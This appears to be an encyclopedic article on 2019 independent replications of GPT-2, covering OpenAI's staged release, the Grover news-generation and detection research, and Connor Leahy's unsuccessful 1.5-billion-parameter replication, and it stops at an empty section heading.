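# Independent replications and scaled successors of GPT-2 in 2019

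## What OpenAI published and withheld in 2019

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that predicts and generates text, which the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. Its largest version has about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that such a program learns in training. In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI reported record scores on several standard tests and declined to release the trained model for fear of misuse. Before OpenAI released the full model in November, university groups, a student and several companies trained their own models of about the same size, and the chipmaker NVIDIA trained a much larger one on the same design. How much work this took depended on what OpenAI had already made public.

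### Predicting the next token

Given a stretch of text, a model like GPT-2 assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In training, the model makes the same kind of prediction on text people have already written. The targets are the input sequence shifted by one token, as Hugging Face's model card *GPT-2* explains, and a mask keeps the model from using later tokens. The text needs no labels, so any large collection will work.

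The probability of a whole text is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the parameters over many thousands of small steps so that the model gives more probability to the tokens that came next. The final parameter values are the model's weights. The model can run on fairly modest hardware, but anyone without the weights file has to repeat the training first.

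A separate program, the tokenizer, produces the tokens. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper that accompanied the announcement, describes a tokenizer that starts from the 256 possible bytes in which computers store text and merges frequent sequences into longer units to form a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It blocks most merges between different kinds of character, because otherwise the vocabulary filled up with variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?". Since every string is a sequence of bytes, the model can assign a probability to any text.

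Perplexity measures how well a model predicts. One takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token, averages these losses over the text, and raises e to the result. For a text of three tokens:

- Probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 give an average loss of (0.693 + 1.386 + 2.079) / 3 = 1.386 and a perplexity of e^1.386 = 4.
- Probabilities of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 give an average loss of 2.079 and a perplexity of 8.

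Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 4 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

Perplexity scores are comparable only if both teams processed the text the same way. Radford and colleagues divided the total loss by each test's own count of words or characters, not by the number of GPT-2 tokens. They also ran "de-tokenizers", small programs that undo odd formatting in the test texts, such as a space between a word and its punctuation. That step alone improved GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points, so a replicator who left it out would get a worse score from an equally good model.

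### The model and its data

GPT-2 is a Transformer, a type of neural network introduced in 2017 and built from a stack of similar layers. At each position in the text, a layer gathers information from earlier positions and then processes it. OpenAI described GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of its 2018 model, GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and training data.

The largest version has 48 layers and represents each token as a list of 1,600 numbers. It reads at most 1,024 tokens at once (its context), twice as many as GPT. Radford and colleagues describe few other changes. They moved layer normalization, which keeps the numbers in a workable range by rescaling them, to the input of each sub-block, and added one more after the last. They multiplied the starting weights of the residual layers by 1/√N, where N is the number of such layers, to keep values from growing too large in a deep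 network. They trained on batches of 512 sequences, or 524,288 tokens per parameter update when the sequences are full length.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes. The paper gives 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1,542 million parameters, but OpenAI later noted in its code repository that the original counts were wrong, which is why the smallest model appears in the literature as both 117M and 124M. The table below uses the corrected counts. Its scores come from the paper, and its release months come from the timeline in OpenAI's November 2019 report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019).

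| Parameters | Layers | Numbers per token | WikiText-103 perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy | Release of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 12 | 768 | 37.50 | 45.99% | February 2019 |
| 355 million | 24 | 1,024 | 26.37 | 55.48% | May 2019 |
| 774 million | 36 | 1,280 | 22.05 | 60.12% | August 2019 |
| 1,558 million | 48 | 1,600 | 17.48 | 63.24% | November 2019 |

WikiText-103 tests how well a model predicts the text of Wikipedia articles. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage, chosen so that a human reader needs at least 50 tokens of context to get it. GPT-2 had no training on either task, but its perplexity of 17.48 on WikiText-103 beat the previous record of 18.3 (lower is better). On LAMBADA, the largest model's accuracy was 52.66%. It rose to 63.24% only after the researchers filtered out stop words (very common words such as "the"), because the model often predicted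 words that could continue the sentence but not end it. Nearly all the later projects used one or both of these tests, so choices like this filter affect how their results compare.

OpenAI built its own training dataset, which it named WebText. Raw web crawls contain a lot of unintelligible text, so Radford and colleagues relied on the users of Reddit, a link-sharing and discussion site, to select pages. They gathered every outbound link that had earned at least 3 "karma", the site's measure of approval, for a total of 45 million links. They extracted the text with two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, dropped links from after December 2017, removed duplicates and did some "heuristic based cleaning" that they did not spell out. Slightly over 8 million documents remained, about 40 GB of text. They removed all of Wikipedia because so many tests draw on it, and filtered out pages in languages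 other than English. Common test sets still shared between 1% and 6% of their eight-word sequences with WebText, though excluding every overlapping LAMBADA example raised the perplexity only from 8.6 to 8.7.

The GPT-2 paper reports that all four models still underfit WebText and that their perplexity on text held back from training was improving with more training time. GPT-2's scores therefore depended partly on when OpenAI stopped training, but the paper does not give the length of training, which matters to anyone trying to replicate the results.

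### What a replicator had to supply

In February 2019 OpenAI published the paper, the weights of the smallest model, the tokenizer, and code for generating text. An early copy of its repository has scripts to download the small model and sample from it, along with a note that the laboratory was "still considering release of the larger models". The code had to build the network before running the small model, so it specified the architecture in detail, and changing a few numbers would produce the large network. The tokenizer could be reused unchanged, and the replicators at Brown University did so.

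The rest they had to find, guess or write:

- **The larger weights.** OpenAI kept back the three bigger models, the 1.5-billion-parameter one longest.
- **The training code.** The public scripts could run a finished model. They did not include the part that feeds in data, computes the errors, updates the parameters and spreads the work over many processors.
- **The data.** OpenAI gave the recipe for WebText and kept the text. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, the Brown group's account from August 2019, complained of "minimal details" on cleaning and could not tell whether their filters matched OpenAI's. OpenAI did publish a sample of WebText in May, too late for the Brown group to use in designing its filters.
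- **The way documents entered the model.** Web pages vary in length and the model reads stretches of 1,024 tokens, so someone has to decide how to cut and join them. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, made what Leahy (2019), in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, calls an educated guess: texts glued together with a special end-of-text token between them.
- **The training settings.** The learning rate is the size of each update, and it normally changes over a run according to a schedule. Radford and colleagues tuned it by hand for each model, using a held-out 5% of WebText, and published neither the values nor the schedule. Leahy was also unsure how they had used dropout, the practice of randomly switching off parts of the network during training so that it relies less on any one of them.
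- **The length of training.** Hugging Face still lists it as undisclosed. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, put it at seven days in a January 2026 post that Willison (2026) quotes, with a cost of about $43,000.

The missing details made a poor result hard to diagnose, though no single one would stop a competent team. A model will train under many reasonable learning-rate schedules, and anyone could collect Reddit's links. But if a copy scored worse than GPT-2, its makers could not easily tell whether the cause was the data, the settings, the length of the run or the way they had scored the test. Gokaslan and colleagues tried several times to reach the GPT-2 researchers about details of the model and its evaluation, without success.

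### Why OpenAI held the model back

OpenAI feared that people would use the model to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. It presented the decision as tentative, calling the release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", and hoped the case would start a discussion of publication norms like those biotechnology and computer security already had.

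OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that "some researchers have the technical capacity to reproduce" its results and open-source them. It intended its release strategy to limit which organizations might do so first and to give the field more time to discuss the implications. Solaiman and colleagues later wrote that, before the announcement, OpenAI was unsure whether and how quickly other laboratories would develop and publish similar systems.

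Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote the next day that another organization would probably need at least a couple of months to reproduce the model. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, welcomed that delay and compared it with the practice in computer security of warning people about a flaw before publishing the details. But he also worried that a foreign power that wanted to sway an election could pay for its own training run, while small organizations that might study the model or build defences could not. He did not conclude whether OpenAI had made the right choice. Hugh Zhang, an editor of the online magazine The Gradient, opposed withholding the model. Zhang (2019) argued in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* that declining to publish does not by itself contain a technology, since others will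 rediscover it within years if not months, and that the public resists deceptive tools better once it knows what they can do. He accepted a short delay, provided that OpenAI named a date.

In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its release strategy again in six months. The phrase "staged release" appeared in May, when OpenAI revised its position, as MIT Technology Review reported that August. Under the May policy, OpenAI would publish the models in order of size, so that people could study each one and the effects of its release before the next came out. It also shared the two largest models with selected partners in AI and security research. The November report describes all of this as a staged process that began in February, which makes it sound more planned than it was.

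When OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter model in May, it listed the likelihood and timing of replication by others among the factors in its decision, and it judged that many actors could already train something as capable. It published the 774-million-parameter version in August and completed its release plan with the full model in November, although it acknowledged that larger language models had come out since August.

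### Replications, scaled successors and their hardware

Here, a replication is a new model of GPT-2's size and design, trained from scratch, whether or not it performs as well. Running OpenAI's weights, or training them further on new text, does not count. A scaled successor is a larger model with the same design. NVIDIA's, which OpenAI's August timeline lists as an "8.3 billion parameter GPT-2 model", has more than five times as many parameters as the original. The missing settings matter most to replicators, who have published scores to match. Builders of a successor can choose their own data and training schedule, and they have more trouble with the computing systems needed to train a larger model.

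A GPU is a processor, originally for computer graphics, that performs many arithmetic operations at once, as training a neural network requires. A TPU is Google's processor for machine learning. Google rents out TPUs through its cloud and counts them in cores, so "v3-256" means 256 third-generation cores. OpenAI trained the largest GPT-2 on 256 such cores, according to Hugging Face. Each third-generation TPU has eight cores, according to a post on the site of the software company Weights & Biases, so OpenAI used the equivalent of 32 TPUs.

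## Grover: a news-writing model of the same size, May 2019

In May 2019, about three months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a model with GPT-2's architecture and 1.5 billion parameters, trained to write news articles. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) wanted to study machine-written disinformation before it became common and to find out how well a program could detect it. They used different data and were not trying to match GPT-2's scores, but they faced most of the problems that a replicator faced, and they published much of what OpenAI had withheld.

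### Data and training

Grover has three sizes. Grover-Base has 124 million parameters and 12 layers, Grover-Large has 355 million parameters and 24 layers, and Grover-Mega has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. Each matches one of OpenAI's GPT-2 models, but Grover has no counterpart to the 774-million-parameter GPT-2. Grover also uses GPT-2's vocabulary.

The team needed news articles with the headline, author, date and source attached. No large collection of these existed, so they built one, RealNews, from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They kept only pages from the 5,000 news domains that Google News indexed, and extracted the text and metadata with Newspaper, a program OpenAI had also used for WebText. They trained the model on articles from the archive's December 2016 to March 2019 snapshots and tested it on articles published in April 2019, which it could not have seen.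 After duplicates were removed, RealNews was 120 GB, three times the size of WebText.

Grover-Mega trained for 800,000 steps on batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The run processed about 419 billion tokens, which the team counted as roughly 20 passes through RealNews. It took two weeks on 256 third-generation TPU cores. The batch size and number of cores were the same as for GPT-2.

Adam, the usual method for computing parameter updates, keeps running statistics for every parameter, and Zellers and colleagues found that the memory this required made training Grover-Mega "all but impossible". They switched to Adafactor, which stores one of those statistics in compressed form. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it keeps 1,000 numbers for the rows and 1,000 for the columns instead of a million. The paper also gives the learning rate, which rose to 0.0001 over the first 10,000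 steps and then declined. Other teams now had working training settings for a model of this size, which OpenAI had not provided.

### Writing from a headline

GPT-2 treats a document as one stream of text. To steer it, a user writes an opening and lets the model continue, which gives only loose control and leaves the human-written opening in place. Grover treats an article as five fields and models their joint probability:

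p(domain, date, authors, headline, body)

The domain is the website's address, which the model uses to imitate that publication's style. Special tokens mark where each field starts and ends. To generate a missing field, the program puts the known fields in a standard order, adds the missing field's start token, and generates text until the model produces the end token.

In one of the team's examples, the user supplies a domain, a date and the headline "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism". Grover generates the body, then an author to match, and finally a new headline that suits the article better than the user's.

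A model that generates fields in any order would normally have to learn every order, and five fields can be ordered in 120 ways. Zellers and colleagues reduced this to at most 32 by randomly splitting each training article's fields into two groups and keeping the standard order within each group. Grover learned to predict the first group and then the second. The team also left out individual fields 10% of the time and everything except the body 35% of the time, so that the model could work from partial metadata or none.

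### Prediction on news

Given the metadata, Grover-Mega reached a perplexity of 8.7 on the bodies of the April 2019 articles. This score is not comparable with GPT-2's on WikiText-103, because the two were calculated on different texts and with different units of counting.

The team compared Grover with GPT-2 only at the two smaller sizes, because OpenAI had not yet released the larger models. Grover-Base and Grover-Large beat the GPT-2 models of the same size by more than 5 points of perplexity. Metadata made a much smaller difference, lowering Grover's perplexity by 0.6 to 0.9 points.

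The two models had the same architecture, size and vocabulary but different training data, so the gap is weak evidence of how well either team trained its models. Grover's data was almost all news and ran up to the month before the test. WebText mixed news with other kinds of page and stopped in 2017, so GPT-2's data lacked many of the names and events in the test articles. Zellers and colleagues suggested WebText's non-news content as a possible cause. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, asked whether the result was obvious. Longer training may also have helped Grover, but nobody could check that while the length of OpenAI's run was unknown.

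Grover showed that a university group could train a model of GPT-2's size and design within months, but not whether anyone had matched GPT-2 at predicting general text.

### How readers rated its propaganda

The team asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to rate 100 articles of each of four kinds: news from mainstream sites such as Reuters and The Guardian, articles from propaganda sites such as Infowars and Natural News, and Grover's versions of each, written from the same metadata. Three people scored every article from 1 to 3 on its style, its content and whether it seemed to come from a trustworthy source.

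Grover's imitations of mainstream news scored below the human-written originals, but raters found its propaganda more trustworthy than human-written propaganda, with an average score of 2.42 against 2.19, a statistically significant difference. Grover's propaganda still largely followed its headlines, scoring 2.64 out of 3 for consistency, against 2.85 for the human version.

But the trust question was whether an article read as though it came from a trustworthy source, which is largely a matter of style. The same NeurIPS reviewer suggested that Grover's propaganda had picked up the style of reputable news, and that a human who rewrote a propaganda piece in the style of The New York Times might get the same improvement. This seems the most likely explanation. The result could still be harmful, because a propagandist might well want that rewriting done cheaply, but the experiment did not measure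 whether anyone believed the articles' claims.

### Detecting machine-written articles

The team then turned Grover into a detector. They added a special token at the end of each article and trained the model to use its internal values at that token to label the article as human-written or machine-written. The training set had 5,000 articles of each kind. The test set had another 8,000, split evenly, so random guessing would score 50%.

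Grover-Mega distinguished real articles from its own fakes with 92% accuracy. The best of the other detectors reached 73%. These included the two smaller GPT-2 models and BERT, a Google model that reads text in both directions and is used mainly to classify text. The team had trained BERT further on RealNews, so unfamiliarity with news does not explain its lower score. Size alone does not explain it either, since Grover also outperformed detectors of similar size.

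Detection accuracy was roughly 90% when the generator and detector were the same size, above 98% when the detector was larger, and below 81% when the generator was larger. Accuracy also depended on having examples from the generator being detected. With only 16 to 256 articles by Grover-Mega and the rest of the 5,000 by Grover-Large, the detector reached about 78%, but it stayed near chance with the Grover-Mega articles alone.

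Zellers and colleagues traced Grover's advantage to how programs choose words. If a program picks tokens strictly according to the model's probabilities, small errors accumulate and the text drifts away from normal prose. Most systems therefore exclude unlikely tokens. Zellers and colleagues used nucleus sampling, in which the program chooses only among the most probable tokens that together hold a share p of the probability, for example 96%.

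Cutting off the least likely tokens leaves a trace. If a human writer's next token falls within the top 96% of the probability mass with probability 0.96, the chance that 100 tokens in a row do so is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 1.7%, and over a full article it is practically zero. An article with no surprising tokens is therefore suspicious, but only a detector that assigns token probabilities similar to the generator's can pick this up. The fakes were hardest to detect at values of p between about 0.92 and 0.98, where neither the drift nor the cut was obvious.

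The 92% may overstate how well the detector would do against a real adversary, whose model would not be so closely related to it. The detector started from Grover-Mega's parameters at step 700,000, and the generator used those from step 800,000 of the same run. The team did this to limit the overlap between them, but another NeurIPS reviewer could not see why the overlap would be small. Later tests on GPT-2's writing were reassuring. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that the Grover-Mega detector told the largest GPT-2's texts from human ones with 90% accuracy, without having trained on any of them.

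The detector's test accuracy is also a poor guide to how many of its flags would be correct in practice, because the test used equal numbers of human and machine-written articles. Suppose that 1 article in 100 is machine-written and the detector misclassifies 8% of each kind. Among 10,000 articles, it would catch 92 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag 792 of the 9,900 human articles, so about nine in ten flagged articles would be human-written. Zellers and colleagues warned on the project page *Grover* (2019) that accuracy might drop in practice and that errors in either direction have serious consequences.

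### Machine-written and false are different things

Grover's detector recognized machine authorship, although the paper's title referred to defending against fake news. Schuster and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tested whether it could also recognize falsehood. In one experiment, Grover answered questions about CNN stories, and the researchers labelled its answers true or false. In another, they added and removed "not" or "no" in New York Times articles to reverse some statements. They trained the Grover-Mega detector again for each task below except the first.

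| What the detector had to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-2's texts from human ones, without GPT-2 examples in training | 90% |
| GPT-2's texts from human ones | 94% |
| Articles with one GPT-2 sentence added from fully human articles | 95% |
| Grover's true answers from its false ones | 71% |
| Articles with ten altered negations from the originals | 65% |
| Articles with two altered negations from the originals | 53% |

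The detector could identify a single machine-written sentence at the end of a human article, but it did little better than guessing when reversing two statements had made an article false. The 71% score was partly due to length, because false answers tended to be longer, and it fell to 62% on short answers. Schuster and colleagues' explanation is that people's style changes when they lie, whereas a language model writes in the same style whether the content is true or false. An honest journalist and a propagandist who use the same writing tool therefore produce text with the same stylistic traces.

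This limitation matters more now that newspapers use such tools. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran a commercial detector on 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025 and found that about 9% were partly or fully AI-generated. The AI-generated articles were 8.2 times as likely as human ones to contain invented claims, so knowing whether AI wrote an article helps somewhat in judging its accuracy, though it cannot show that anyone meant to deceive.

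### The argument for releasing a generator

Zellers and colleagues concluded from the detection results that researchers must release strong generators. If a model is the best detector of its own writing, keeping it private leaves everyone else with weaker defences. Yejin Choi, a University of Washington professor on the team, told GeekWire, a technology news site, "We have to be one step ahead of potential misuse."

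Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student and the paper's first author, argued for releasing the model in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* (2019). He thought the immediate danger was small, since Grover's articles were easy to detect and a propagandist would still need a lot of human labour to keep them on message. A serious adversary could also train its own model, perhaps a much larger one, because Grover-Mega had cost only about $35,000 by his count ($25,000 for computing time and $10,000 for data, according to the paper). Researchers needed the weights to study attacks and build detectors. He thought an online demonstration that let them probe the model without downloading it would either fail to stop misuse or hinder their work.

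Writing for OpenAI, Solaiman and colleagues agreed that release had benefits for defence, but answered that "releasing models enables misuse itself and defenses are not impenetrable". When OpenAI published its own detector in November, it acknowledged that adversaries could use the detector to evade detection. An attacker could generate many articles, run each one through the detector and publish only those it labels as human-written. If the detector labels 8% of fakes as human-written, an attacker who generates 100 can expect about eight to use. Zellers and colleagues had tried a related kind of filtering and found that it did not work well on long texts, so evasion may be harder than this calculation suggests.

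OpenAI's detector also weakened the premise that a generator is its own best detector. It was based on RoBERTa, which does not generate text and has a different architecture and tokenizer from GPT-2, yet it identified the largest GPT-2's writing with about 95% accuracy. When OpenAI trained both kinds of model for the task, RoBERTa consistently beat a GPT-2 of the same capacity. In *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023) later found something similar for a method that needs no training examples. The method compares the probability a model gives to a passage with the probability it gives to slightly altered versions. A model with 125 million parameters did nearly as well, on average, as generators detecting their own output, and it recognized ChatGPT's writing better than a 6.7-billion-parameter model of the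 same family did.

The case for release therefore depends on defenders having examples of generated text, even if Grover is not the best detector of its own output. In May, OpenAI met only part of that need by publishing samples of GPT-2's output while withholding the larger models. Solaiman and colleagues found that accuracy could collapse when the fakes used a sampling method missing from the detector's training data, and that further training GPT-2 on extremist texts made its output much harder for Grover to detect. Researchers with the weights can produce new examples for each such case.

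An adversary with a larger model is the harder problem for Zellers's argument. He named this as the real danger, and Grover was least accurate at detecting text from models larger than itself. Publishing Grover-Mega gave defenders a good detector for text from models up to its size, but a weaker one for text from larger models.

### From application form to open download

The team's first release resembled OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. Anyone could try Grover through an online demonstration or download the code, including the training code, and the weights of Grover-Base and Grover-Large. People applied for Grover-Mega or RealNews through a form, according to an August 2019 copy of the project's instructions preserved by the software index ecosyste.ms. The University of Washington's *Application to download RealNews dataset* limits both to research and education, and forbids users to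 profit from them or pass them on.

Zellers and his colleagues checked every applicant and shared Grover-Mega with more than 30 research teams. Zellers was unhappy with the arrangement because it took a lot of time and because, as he wrote in The Gradient, the team had made up the rules "in a completely unilateral way", so the next group with a larger model might choose different ones. He wanted the research community to agree on shared norms, and suggested that reviewers might study the code of a smaller version of a model and then vote on whether to release the full one.

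On 17 September 2019 the team let anyone download Grover-Mega without filling in a form, while RealNews still required an application. Several other large language models were public by then, and the team saw little harm in adding one more. OpenAI did not release its own 1.5-billion-parameter model until November. By that time, the Brown University group had already used the Grover code as the starting point for its copy of GPT-2.

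## Connor Leahy's attempt at the Technical University of Munich, June 2019

In the spring of 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model with GPT-2's design and 1.5 billion parameters. Unlike the Grover team, which had built a model to write news and never tried to match GPT-2's scores, Leahy wanted to reproduce GPT-2, including its training data. In early June he mistakenly believed he had succeeded. His model did worse on standard tests than the smallest GPT-2, which was already public.

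Leahy (2019) published a technical account and a long essay on 6 June, and planned to release the weights on 1 July unless somebody talked him out of it. In two more posts on 13 June, he conceded that the model was weak and announced that he would not release it. He later co-founded EleutherAI, a collective of open-source AI researchers, according to the Open Source Initiative's *When hackers take on AI*.

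### A borrowed machine

Leahy had taught himself machine learning in his spare time. He writes in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that when he started, he had never used a TPU or a Transformer and remembered almost nothing of TensorFlow, Google's software library for building neural networks. He spent about 200 hours on the project, most of them in April and May, working on an old laptop in the university's computer lab.

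Leahy spent €600 to €800 of his own money on cloud services. About €500 of that went on downloading and processing the text, according to *GPT2*, the GitHub repository where he published his training code under the user name ConnorJL. The training run would have cost far more, but Google lent him the processors for free.

The loan came from the TensorFlow Research Cloud (TFRC), which gave researchers free use of a cluster of 1,000 TPUs, according to *A junior student cracked an incredible AI model on his own*, Wen's report for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Leahy began with a few single second-generation TPUs. Whenever he ran short of computing power he "casually mentioned it to the TFRC Team", and to his surprise they usually gave him what he asked for. He got a group of 256 second-generation cores this way and, separately, a v3-512, which has twice as many third-generation cores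 as OpenAI used for GPT-2. He says the team asked for no rigorous qualifications or formal application, though he did have a research post of sorts at the Max Planck Institute of Psychiatry, where he was using the same TPUs on a system to recognize features in images of neurons.

In February, Howard had worried that small organizations could not pay for a training run of this size. Leahy could not have paid for one either, but the price mattered less than expected because Google was willing to lend spare processors to a student. Nobody outside Google could have predicted that from the price.

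The v3-512 was preemptible, meaning Google could take it back at any moment, so the roughly week-long run had interruptions. Leahy had also trained two smaller models, and he released both. A 117-million-parameter version took a week on a single TPU, and a larger one he called PrettyBig took a week on the 256 second-generation cores. PrettyBig was slightly larger than the biggest model OpenAI had released by June 2019, which made it, by his reckoning, the largest public GPT-2 model at the time.

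Leahy spent much of the 200 hours on software faults that had little to do with language models. According to Google's documentation, a program could join several single TPUs by passing their names in a list, but his code worked on one TPU and crashed on two. After hours of searching for his own mistake, he opened Google's source code and found that nobody had written the feature. When a model was too big for a TPU's memory, sometimes the only error message he got was "Socket Closed", which had several other possible causes.

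### Why the usual optimizer did not fit

Leahy made the largest change in his recipe because of memory limits. He assumed that OpenAI had trained GPT-2 with Adam, but he could not work out how they had fitted it onto a third-generation TPU.

Training with Adam requires four numbers for every parameter. They are the parameter itself, its gradient (how much a small change in the parameter would change the error), a running average of past gradients and a running average of their squares. In the usual 32-bit format each number takes 4 bytes, which makes 16 bytes per parameter:

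1.558 billion parameters × 16 bytes ≈ 24.9 GB

A third-generation TPU core has 16 GB of memory. The 512 cores had more than 8,000 GB in total, but in data parallelism, the usual arrangement, each core holds a full copy of the model and processes a different share of the training examples. Adding cores therefore speeds up training but doesn't help the model fit in memory.

Leahy also tried 16-bit numbers and still ran out of memory. If each of the four numbers takes 2 bytes, the total is about 12.5 GB, which leaves 3.5 GB for the intermediate results needed to compute the gradients. GPT-2's largest version compares each position in the text with the others in 25 parallel "attention heads" per layer. For one sequence of 1,024 tokens, those comparisons produce 25 × 1,024 × 1,024 scores in each of 48 layers, or about 2.5 GB at 2 bytes each. The remaining gigabyte is too small for everything else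 the layers produce, unless the program discards some results and recomputes them later.

He therefore used Adafactor, as the Grover team did in the same months for the same reason. Shazeer and Stern (2018), in *Adafactor*, estimate each entry in a matrix of averaged squared gradients from its row and column sums:

estimate = row sum × column sum / total of all entries

A matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) has row sums of 3 and 7, column sums of 4 and 6, and a total of 10. The estimated rows are (1.2, 1.8) and (2.8, 4.2), which are close to the original.

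Shazeer and Stern also showed how to drop the other running average, momentum, and Leahy's code leaves it out by default. For the whole model, Adafactor then stores roughly 2.3 million numbers, about 9 MB in 32-bit format, while Adam would store 3.1 billion, or 12.5 GB.

### Other departures from GPT-2

Leahy followed OpenAI's recipe for WebText, but he started from a list of Reddit links that someone else had already filtered and that extended past OpenAI's cutoff of December 2017. He extracted the text from the pages with Newspaper alone, whereas OpenAI had also used Dragnet. He then converted variant forms of the same character to one standard form and discarded texts shorter than about 20 tokens.

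Leahy relied partly on guesswork and partly on taste in deciding how to feed documents to the model. A TPU accepts only inputs of a fixed size, so his program joined texts end to end and cut out stretches of the right length. Each training example needed 1,025 tokens, 1,024 as inputs and one more as the last target. If no text is shorter than 128 tokens, joining nine is always enough. He also took what he called "artistic freedom" and built 70% of the examples only from texts of at least 512 tokens, so the model saw long documents more often than they occurred in the data.

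OpenAI had not published its learning-rate schedule or explained its use of dropout, so Leahy chose his own settings. By default, his code raises the learning rate to 0.00025 over the first 2,000 steps and then lowers it along a cosine curve. Dropout switches off 10% of the values at each of three places in the network. Each model's settings file can override these defaults. The Grover team's learning rate peaked at 0.0001 after a 10,000-step warm-up. Their paper came out at the end of May, when Leahy had done most of his work.

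### What the tests showed

In the first week of June, Leahy's case that he had replicated GPT-2 rested mostly on similarities between the two models. According to Wen's report, they had the same number of parameters, used similar data and computing resources, and produced output of similar quality. Only the claim about output quality was evidence of how well Leahy's model worked, and a proper evaluation contradicted it.

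OpenAI helped Connor Leahy evaluate his model. In *Addendum*, Leahy (2019) reports perplexities on LAMBADA, WikiText2 (a smaller version of WikiText-103) and Penn Treebank (a collection of newspaper text). The first two rows of the table are his figures, and the last is from OpenAI's GPT-2 paper. Lower perplexity is better.

| Model | WikiText2 | LAMBADA | Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 18.67 | 8.63 | 36.51 |
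| Leahy's model, 1.5 billion parameters | 43.79 | 109.47 | 202.29 |
| GPT-2, smallest version | 29.41 | 35.13 | 65.85 |

The paper's scores for the largest GPT-2 are within one point of those in the first row, so the rows are close enough to compare. Leahy's model scored worse on every test than a model with less than a tenth of its parameters. On LAMBADA, the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct continuations was about one-thirteenth of the full GPT-2's. Leahy judged that his model was probably less dangerous at generating text than the 117-million-parameter GPT-2.

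Leahy also withdrew the evidence he had shown the week before. He had let training and test data mix, which makes a model look better than it is, because it has already seen some of the answers. This may have happened because, according to the technical post, he saw little reason to hold back a test set and trained on all of his long texts. He had also used measures whose mathematics he did not understand. The samples he had published came from a version of the model saved about halfway through training.

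Leahy blamed the lapse on nerves. He had as much hardware as OpenAI and code as close to the paper as he could make it, so he assumed the result would be as good. Once he realized what he might have, he "got cold feet" and acted rashly. His software can't have helped, since the notes on his code warn that evaluation does not work on groups of TPUs and that users must disable it there. A team with a working test would probably have seen the scores stall within a day or two.

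### An unexplained failure

Leahy never established what went wrong. On 13 June he thought he had found the quirks holding the model back and that they would be easy to fix, but he decided not to continue. In notes he posted with the code after that decision, he wrote that he could not reproduce GPT-2's full performance, did not know why, and had not been able to track down a bug.

Adafactor is the most obvious possible cause, since it was the biggest deliberate change, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Zellers and colleagues used it to train Grover-Mega, which was the same size, and got a good model. Shazeer and Stern had tested it on English-to-German translation and found results comparable to Adam's.

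Adafactor is easier to misuse, though. Shazeer and Stern tested Adam with momentum switched off, as it is in Leahy's Adafactor code. With a gradual warm-up of the learning rate, the translations scored 23.6 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, almost the same as the 23.4 with momentum. Without the warm-up, switching off momentum cut the score from 23.1 to 0.1. Leahy's defaults include a warm-up and one of the remedies that Shazeer and Stern proposed for the instability, so he had not missed the problem. But the experiment shows that a seemingly minor setting can ruin a run without producing an error message.

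The data seems a less likely cause than a fault in the training itself. Newer links, a different text extractor and a bias toward long documents might each worsen the score on some test by a few points, and results on Penn Treebank's old newspaper text may be sensitive to such differences. But they are unlikely to make a model of this size perform worse than one twelve times smaller on all three tests. One possible training fault is in the starting values of the weights, because Leahy changed how his code sets them between the notes he posted before the reversal and those he posted after it.

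The amount of hardware is a poor guide to the quality of Leahy's model, because a badly configured run can use a lot of compute and still produce a weak model. Leahy had twice as many cores as OpenAI for about the same time, if Karpathy's later figure of seven days for GPT-2 is right.

### The argument for release

Leahy wrote his roughly 11,000-word essay of 6 June, *GPT2, Counting Consciousness and the Curious Hacker*, while he still thought his copy was as strong as the original. He believed that information should be free and was angry that OpenAI had kept the model private. According to Wen, he also thought the project was cool.

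Leahy's main argument was that machine-written misinformation was coming whatever OpenAI did, and that people would cope with it better if they met the technology in the open and learned to question what they read. Hugh Zhang had made a similar case in February. Leahy disagreed with the Grover team about detectors. Zellers wanted generators published so that researchers could build better detection programs. Leahy objected that someone who relies on such a program has only moved their trust from their own judgement to a machine's.

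Leahy did not release the weights with the essay. He asked readers for counterarguments, gave them more than three weeks to respond, and promised to change his plans if one convinced him.

### The reversal

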